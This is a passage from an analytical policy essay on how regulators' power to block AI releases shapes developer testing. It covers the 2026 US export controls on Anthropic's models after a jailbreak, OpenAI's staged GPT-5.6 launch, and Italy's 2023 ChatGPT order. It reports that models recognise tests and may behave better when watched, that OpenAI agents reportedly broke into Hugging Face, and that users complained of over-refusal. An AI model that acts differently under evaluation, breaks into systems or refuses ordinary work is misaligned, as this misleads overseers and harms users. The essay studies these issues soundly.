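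The sources blamed OpenAI's short testing of o3 on pressure to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Fear of refusal is a poor explanation, because developers had made only voluntary testing commitments to the US and British governments at the time. If a regulator had been able to refuse o3 for lack of evidence, OpenAI would have had more reason to test it for longer.

More recent figures don't show whether total testing time has kept falling, because they measure the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that this was between two and three weeks for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the June 2026 executive order, the government asks for up to 30 days of access, which R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes as down from 90.

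OpenAI said that outside testers finished their safety tests only after employees across the company had begun using the model. The power to block a public release gives the developer no reason to finish testing before internal use, unless the reviewer can block internal use too.

Some testing has since become slower. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says that the company now demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, that these requirements slow its releases, and that it has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company dates the stronger safeguards to July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This account comes from OpenAI alone. The break-in alone could have led to the changes, but Congress was debating powers to block models in the same months, so the timing does not show whether the break-in,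 the debate or both were responsible.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes how Fable 5's safeguards were reworked and retested before the US government let the model return. The threat of refusal is a more convincing cause of this work because the work addressed the government's specific objection.

### Missing reports and minor updates

Some developers release models with no published safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports an October 2026 study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 had a safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and the study gave no comparable figure for US developers.

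China's binding rules mostly cover AI applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities. A company therefore risks little by not publishing one. Speed, secrecy and the lack of a requirement explain the gap in published assessments at least as well as a wish to hide bad results from a reviewer.

American companies have left gaps as well. Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. No US regulator could have refused either release for lack of a report, so commercial speed or the companies' own definitions more easily explain both cases.

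Such definitions matter more once a reviewer's duties or powers depend on them. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations and had left those changes out of the model card. It considered Gemini 3.0 Pro its most recent "new" flagship under its safety framework. The changes may well have been harmless, but a reviewer that has approved the earlier model has to take the company's word for that. "Minor" can also describe either the amount of extra training or its effect on behaviour.

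A developer can call a model an upgrade without disclosing less about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, reports new safety evaluations although the company says the model does not advance its capability frontier. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which followed on July 24, Anthropic reasons partly that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This is a sensible way to save effort if the earlier assessment was sound, but otherwise the later one may repeat its mistake.

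### Preparing a model for a known test

A developer that knows what a test contains can train the model on similar problems, and the score may then rise faster than safety does. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper of November 13, 2026 that single-prompt tests and the refusal rates they produce may not reveal how models behave in real use. A model could refuse a request at first but comply after the user rephrases it several times. Training that only raised the refusal rate on single prompts would improve a widely used measure without fixing this weakness.

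The best-documented case of selective testing in AI had a commercial motive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4. Companies could publish only the scores they liked. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the study. No regulator was involved, and companies have the same reason to pick their best result whether they want customers or approval. Proving that the threat of refusal caused such selection would require further evidence, such as a developer that reported every result until a reviewer introduced a pass mark.

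### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can tell a test from real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it could make a test misleading even if the developer is honest. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in September with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models were given the transcripts and asked questions designed to reveal which kind they took each one for. Shown one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

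The result depends on which transcripts are used. Every model rated conversations produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model had produced a real-use transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues measured only what models can detect when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or behave differently as a result.

Evidence on behaviour is mixed:

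- *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), from November, cites studies that link a model's remarks about being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested, and its willingness to comply with harmful requests changed.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), from October, cites a study in which such remarks had little effect on behaviour. Another study it cites found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.
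- In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), from August, 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning in every condition.
- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), from May, likewise found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, and cautions that they may notice without writing it down.

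*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable. If a regulator threatened to block any model that made such remarks, developers would have a reason to train them away. The model might still recognise the tests, but the regulator would lose its most visible warning that this was happening.

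The resemblance to Volkswagen is limited because its engineers wrote their software to deceive, whereas AI models seem to acquire the ability to detect tests as they become more capable. Studies have found that this ability grows with model size, and commercial pressure for capable models is enough to explain it. The prospect of refusal could still make the problem worse by accident. A developer that trains several versions and submits the one with the best safety score may be choosing the one that behaves best when it detects a test. This is conjecture, since no study has yet compared submitted versions with discarded ones.

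Reviewers can make their tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company, where each worked as a research assistant with opportunities to sabotage safety work. They also tested how well the models could tell the simulation from real use. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that a similar set-up greatly reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. To find out which features reveal a test, the Institute took tasks from its staff's real use of a coding assistant and ran them in the simulation. If a model identifies these real tasks as tests too, it is probably reacting to the simulated surroundings, which the Institute can change without rewriting the tasks.

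## The United States blocks one model and stages another, June to July 2026

In June 2026, the US government intervened in two AI releases. It first imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the company withdrew them from all customers in response. Two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers first. The Anthropic case was a deployment block, while the OpenAI case was officially a request. Whether the request was also a threat depends on what officials had implied would happen if OpenAI refused.

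| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| June 26 | The department lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
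| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### The June 2 order

The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* that political infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the testing should be had delayed the order for weeks.

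The text in the Federal Register gave several agencies 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and a framework for voluntary cooperation with developers. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could ask for that decision while a model was still in development.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later, when the agencies still had most of their 60 days left. The company had no published threshold to stay below and no procedure for settling a disagreement about a safeguard. Even so, Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources as saying the government had made clear to Anthropic that this launch would be the order's first test case.

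The order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and another section preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence under export law ten days later without violating the order.

### Three days from launch to suspension

Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, and the government learned of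 their report.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12, before the order arrived. A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough and had claimed its chief executive could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused a fix. The source said officials gave no details in the first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Both accounts come from unnamed people with an interest in how the dispute looked.

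If the company's account is right, officials did threaten a block that day, but the threat could hardly have made the model safer, because Anthropic did not know what to repair and could not have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. By the official's account, Anthropic had a chance to offer a repair and missed it. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick when the government had first raised its concern, whether it had requested a voluntary pause, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to respond (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

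The order was a letter from Lutnick that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account of the letter. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

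Bloomberg reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026) that he cited possible use of the models by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The two reports are compatible because Lutnick named a danger that export law recognises but, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details about why these models posed it.

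Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds. One is a 2018 statute on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule under which the department can tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence user. Both uses were new:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
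- In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that letting foreigners use software over the internet, without transferring the technology, was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access.
- The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the licence requirement covered every foreign national.

The law firm did accept that the finding of risk had some factual basis in the models' reported offensive abilities. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also called this use of export law unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

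Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the order, because letters of this kind do not require a formal review. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the bureau had acted on an evaluation of the models' risks and not on a phone call, but he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred to CAISI.

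### How the two models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the list as roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

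The most important safeguard at this stage was probably the list of approved users. If officials feared that a model would reach foreign intelligence services, they could reduce the risk by choosing who used it, without changing its classifiers. The public version could not return on those terms because anyone could sign up for it.

On June 30 Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), his letter said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) also describes the commitments as the letter's stated basis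 for lifting the controls.

Anthropic's account gives much more space to a new classifier than to the commitments. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. If the classifier mattered most, the government obtained a repair to one model, whereas if the commitments did, it gained influence over models that did not yet exist. Both were in place before the controls ended, so the timing does not show which mattered more.

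### The new classifier and the promises

Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier triggers, Fable 5 tells the user, and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the behaviour over 99% of the time, while CyberScoop reports 99.9%. Anthropic also says the few replies that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

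The difference would matter to a persistent attacker, since a safeguard that blocks a high share of individual requests can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, that would fall to 10%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly so that it can find and stop jailbreaks.

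Anthropic promised to reduce the extra false alarms the classifier caused for ordinary programmers. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions. The complaints do not measure how common the problem was, and Fable 5 already had biology safeguards at its first launch. CyberScoop expected defensive security work to become harder too.

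Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that "materially advance" the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with company staff on hand during the tests. The company said it would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its threat intelligence before publication, and supply computing power for government research. It would also join a software vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order had created.

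Some of this continued existing practice. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both government bodies tested several early versions of the company's classifiers, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. Anthropic had also spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind the June order. The changes mainly increased the scale of this work, through additions such as dedicated staff and more computing power. Lutnick could also reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, which gave the company a new reason to continue what it had previously done by choice.

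### A scale for judging jailbreaks

The most general proposal to come out of the episode was a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposed four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
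| Breadth | It works for few offensive tasks | It works for many |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

Developers would respond fastest to the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were already using to devastate banking systems. Anthropic would start deploying preliminary protections against these as soon as it confirmed their severity. It also planned a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and a programme for outside researchers to submit them.

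In the June dispute, such a scale would have shown where the sides disagreed. Anthropic would have given Amazon's finding a low score for capability gain, while the officials in Fox Business' account would have given it a high one, because they believed the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Somebody would still have had to decide who was right, and the draft does not specify who. It also does not specify how to combine the four scores, for example when a jailbreak is easy to use but adds little to an attacker's abilities.

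Capability gain is also flawed as a standard because it is measured against tools that are already widely available, so each new release raises the baseline for the next. If several developers each release a slightly more capable model with similar weaknesses, each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model adds little, even though the total danger grows.

The proposal also helps show what the order caused. Anthropic considered the reported behaviour routine defensive work that its classifiers had blocked only out of caution. The finding would probably have been a low priority under the company's own scale, and fixing it meant annoying customers who already thought the safeguards too broad. Anthropic would probably not have trained this classifier within three weeks if the models had stayed on sale. The order therefore explains the new classifier convincingly, but it explains the government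 testing much less well.

### Whether the risk fell

To support its claim that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, Anthropic repeated the work in Amazon's report with several such models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

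Some outside experts agreed with much of this. A cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research told Fortune (2026) that it was not geared towards offensive use. Other specialists told CyberScoop that nobody had shown a way to reach the dangerous new capabilities that worried officials. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a coalition of leading experts argued that weaker models had the same issue. Their support makes Anthropic's claim more credible, but they were judging what the researchers had shown. Officials may have worried about what a foreign service could do with it given more time.

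If Anthropic is right that other models, including Opus 4.8, could do the same work, the classifier barely reduced the risk. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so an attacker might not have to leave Fable 5 and would then face only Opus 4.8's own safeguards. If the officials are right that the workaround unlocked the more advanced model's full abilities, the classifier closed a serious gap. Even then, the published success rate covers only the one technique that Amazon reported.

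CAISI may have broader results. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Techopedia reports that CAISI also verified the figure of over 99%, but Anthropic's account does not include that claim.

CAISI reportedly praised both the old and new safeguards, so its verdict does not show that the new ones are better. The verdict is also awkward for the government, because Kessler had pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. If CAISI considered the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, the department either acted before CAISI had reached that view, relied on other evidence, or wanted a standard that even those safeguards did not meet. CAISI could clear this up by publishing its tests. But days after the June 2 order, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations,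 according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

The suspension also deprived Mythos 5's early users, organisations that looked for weaknesses in important systems in order to repair them, of the model for two weeks. Baran reported that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban hampered such work. Nobody has estimated how many vulnerabilities went unrepaired as a result, so it is impossible to say whether the order made computer systems safer overall. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that Anthropic blocked the behaviour the government had objected to.

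### Thirteen days of GPT-5.6 for selected customers

By late June OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to start with a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

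Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. According to Techopedia, he reportedly warned Altman not to release it publicly without approval. OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary, and a White House official later told Axios, in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, that "no such permission is required or granted". Yet Lutnick had written on June 30 about working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

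No official publicly said what would happen if OpenAI refused. But the government had forced a rival's models off the market twelve days before the call to Altman, and the source said officials were treating models of that calibre the same way as OpenAI's. These circumstances implied a block clearly enough to count the request as a threat of one. They do not prove that the threat changed OpenAI's mind, and the same source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic suspended its models.

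The preview began on June 26. It had 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. OpenAI proposed partners and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the launch. The models became generally available on July 9, as Holmberg (2026) had reported they would in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

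OpenAI had built the main safeguards before the wait began. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on the first day of the preview, describes training the models to refuse prohibited requests, checking their output as they produce it, and reviewing suspicious accounts. It also reports over 700,000 GPU hours of automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, gives the same figure and a similar list of safeguards. Like the card OpenAI issued for the preview, it rates all three models "High" for cyber and biological risk and none "Critical" for cyber.

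The July card mentions a new kind of classifier that monitors a model's internal activity while the model writes an answer. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* described the same classifier during the preview, so OpenAI did not add it in response to CAISI's final tests. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, but this figure does not compare them with the preview version's safeguards.

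OpenAI probably did not rebuild the model or its safeguards during the 13 days, but it may have adjusted them. The company had said it would use feedback from the preview to reduce unnecessary blocks, and it could change how readily a classifier triggers without changing the description of the system. If so, the safeguards may have become looser in places, since customers have reason to complain when harmless requests are blocked, while attackers don't report harmful requests that get through.

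The testing is harder to attribute to the government than the delay. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that human testers would spend two more weeks attacking the model before launch, and Altman told staff that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after the preview. The wait was almost exactly that long. OpenAI also planned to keep testing after release, so it would probably have done much of this work anyway, but with the public already using the model. The request moved that work before the general release, added CAISI's tests, and restricted access that OpenAI would otherwise have offered more widely from the start.

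It is uncertain whether GPT-5.6 was dangerous enough to justify this. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. But Irregular, a security company that tested Sol, rated it about equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. OpenAI's tests placed Sol just behind an earlier Mythos model at exploiting known software flaws, which supports the official view that its abilities were "Mythos-like".

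The case for holding back Luna, the smallest model, is weaker. It scored below GPT-5.5, already on the market, on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges, but most customers had to wait for it too. It isn't clear whether officials asked for this or OpenAI chose to launch the three models together. A request that treated the models separately could have let OpenAI release Luna, the cheapest, immediately.

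OpenAI complied but objected. It wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the preview as the quickest way to a broad release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. A company would be expected to comply with a reviewer that might impose something worse, so OpenAI's compliance does not show that it thought the review useful.

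### The review process after July

Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules for frontier model releases. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the route in the June order. This was the clearest official statement of the threat, which the bureau had shown in June that it would carry out.

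The finished framework, which Stanciuc described in August, remained voluntary, but the possibility of an export control order gives the government much of the leverage of a licensing system. Developers do not get what such a system would normally offer, such as a published standard, a decision deadline, or a licence that protects them if they meet its conditions.

The framework covers only models that officials and developers consider new or dangerous enough. Anthropic promised expanded access only for models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It launched Claude Sonnet 5 on the day Lutnick lifted the controls, and Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Based on how it described the two models, Anthropic could argue that neither launch triggered the promise, though it may have shared both with officials anyway. The classified NSA test could remove this discretion,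 but outsiders cannot see the threshold or check that officials apply it consistently.

Federal review may also have influenced OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but the delay alone is not evidence of another official request, even though OpenAI had complied with one before.

### Better preparation or arbitrary power

The best argument for the June order is that officials had to act before they could know how serious the jailbreak was. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If the workaround had been as broad as officials feared, foreign services could have used it while experts argued. Nobody could have undone that damage, whereas the government could lift a suspension, and did so after 18 days. On this view, the later finding that weaker models could do the same work does not make the original decision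 wrong, because officials did not have that finding when they acted.

The argument would be stronger if the government had shared its evidence immediately. Anthropic compared its model with others during the suspension. Officials could have asked for that comparison before ordering the suspension, perhaps while limiting suspicious requests. The evacuation analogy also fails if other models that stayed on sale had the same danger. The four House members asked whether the department had tested comparable models against the same standard. If it had not, Anthropic may have had its product suspended for a weakness that its competitors shared.

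Critics saw a licensing system with no rules. Roytburg and Nolan cite Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as saying in effect that the country now had an informal licensing system without firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. A regulator that works this way can favour one developer over another, and the losing company has no published criteria to cite in an appeal.

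Anthropic had particular reason to suspect unequal treatment because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February, after the company declined to provide a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. There is no direct evidence that this dispute influenced the June order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that the government was not simply retaliating against Anthropic, although it was a request rather than an order and led to a preview rather than a suspension.

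The interventions also affected US allies, whose cyber capabilities were set back by the loss of the models, Axios reported. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and another reason for Europe to develop its own AI. If other countries build or buy models that US officials cannot block, the next US threat to block a model will do less to limit what attackers can obtain.

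A block of this kind may also discourage the reporting that exposed the problem. A developer has a reason to give outside researchers less access, or to bind them to secrecy, if it could lose its main product over a narrow flaw they find. Anthropic instead invited more reports through its new submission programme, though it also promised to pass significant findings to the government quickly. Other companies might choose differently.

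The review of GPT-5.6 caused much less disruption. Nobody lost a tool they already depended on, and OpenAI's experts could answer the government's questions before the general launch. Most of the difference came from timing, though OpenAI's early cooperation and the example the government had made of Anthropic also contributed. An objection before launch can postpone a product, but one raised three days after launch interrupts the work of everyone who has started using it.

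## Regulators' orders in Europe and Asia

After Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT in 2023, it published a list of changes that would allow the service to return. Researchers can therefore compare each demand with what OpenAI did, much as they have compared presidents' objections to bills with the final text. The US government published no such list of changes when it forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026.

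### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, potentially including 440 people in Italy. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Because ChatGPT cannot answer people without processing what they type, the order in practice blocked its deployment there. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company responded by blocking Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

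OpenAI had fixed the bug on the day it found it, but the Garante objected to much more than the bug. It believed OpenAI had not properly told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for training models on that data. It also objected that ChatGPT made false statements about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages although it offered the service only to people over 13.

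OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on April 5 and then asked it to lift the order. The authority agreed to suspend the block if OpenAI met seven demands by April 30 (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). Two more demands had later deadlines. OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day (ANSA, 2023), ending a 29-day block.

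The authority later recorded OpenAI's answers to all nine demands in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024):

| Demand | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| 1. Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on their data | Published a privacy policy that covers training |
| 2. Let people object to this use of their data | Added an online form for Europeans |
| 3. Let people correct false personal data, or delete it if correction is technically impossible | Took requests by email or through the same form, and continued to research correction |
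| 4. Show users the privacy notice before they register | Put links on the home, login and registration pages |
| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| 6. Let users keep their own conversations out of training | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Ask users in Italy their age and turn away those who are too young | Asked new users for a birth date, refused under-13s, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
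| 8. Propose real age verification by May 31 and introduce it by September 30 | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15, with content agreed in advance | Arranged an interview, newspaper notices and a web page without prior agreement |

OpenAI could meet most of the first seven demands by changing its website and legal documents. None required it to retrain the model. Changing the legal basis for training, for example, did not necessarily mean changing the data. Under EU law, a company can rely on legitimate interest without asking for consent if its reasons for using the data outweigh the interests of the people concerned.

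The demand about false statements concerned the model most directly, and OpenAI did the least to meet it. A language model has no separate, editable record for each person. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that it corrected errors where it could, for instance through further training, and otherwise stopped the model from giving out the information. A year later the Garante considered the problem far from resolved.

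Weak age checks were easy to introduce. The Garante at first asked only for a check on the age that users declared, which a child can get past by entering a false date of birth. Stronger checks took until the autumn. OpenAI proposed five methods in May, the Garante left the choice to the company, and in late September OpenAI named Yoti as its choice. Users could scan an identity document or let Yoti estimate their age from a selfie. The estimate had an error of 1.79 years, which makes it hard to tell a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old. After a short trial, OpenAI also offered a credit card check.

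OpenAI adopted these stronger age checks only for users in Italy, which is good evidence that the order caused the change. If the company had wanted them for its own reasons, it would probably have introduced them elsewhere too.

The evidence that the order caused OpenAI to adopt the new legal basis is weaker. OpenAI told the Garante that it had begun documenting its legitimate interest on January 11, 2023, finished a first draft on February 24 and updated its privacy policy on March 14, all before the block. The draft it submitted has the February date. The order may therefore have sped up and clarified a change that OpenAI was already making. ANSA reported that, among the other changes, OpenAI had made additional information available throughout Europe, not only in Italy, and in some cases outside Europe.

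### A late campaign, a fine and an annulment

The information campaign caused the longest dispute, although it required no change to ChatGPT. OpenAI published its newspaper notices on the day of the deadline, and three days later the Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it. OpenAI then offered to run messages on television and radio. In June the Garante replied that the plan fell below its expectations and was unlikely to reach the intended audience.

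By then ChatGPT had been back for almost two months. The April order had made its return conditional on only the first seven demands, so the Garante had given up its strongest leverage before the campaign was due. This may help explain why the campaign failed, just as lost leverage may help explain why drug companies are late with studies due after approval. But it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI submitted its age-verification plan on time, and that was also due after ChatGPT's return. OpenAI blamed the campaign's failure on the company's small size and the short deadline.

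In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its 2023 worldwide turnover, and ordered a new six-month campaign. Of the fine, €9 million was for the missing legal basis, poor notices and lack of age checks before the block, and €5.68 million was for the failed campaign. The remaining €320,000 was for failing to report to the Garante the March 2023 data breach that had started the investigation.

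OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on March 18, 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. The judge ruled that the Garante no longer had authority over the case, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken data protection law.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company with no establishment in the EU can face every national authority at once. If it has one, the authority of the country where it is established leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it as the company's EU establishment on February 15, 2024, nine months before the fine.

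The Garante had tried to split the case. It sent Ireland the part about inaccurate statements about people, which it treated as a continuing violation, but kept the violations it considered finished before the Irish subsidiary gained recognition. The judge rejected this split. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the national authorities coordinate, and held that a whole case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The Garante has since temporarily removed its decision from its website.

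Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can still punish OpenAI for its conduct around the launch. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), presumes that the Irish authority will take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape* doubts that it can, because its authority depends on OpenAI's establishment in Ireland, which did not exist when the conduct took place. The Board's opinion favours the law firm's reading, since it would make little sense to transfer a case to an authority that could not decide it. But the judge did not explain how Ireland could gain authority over conduct that had already ended, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

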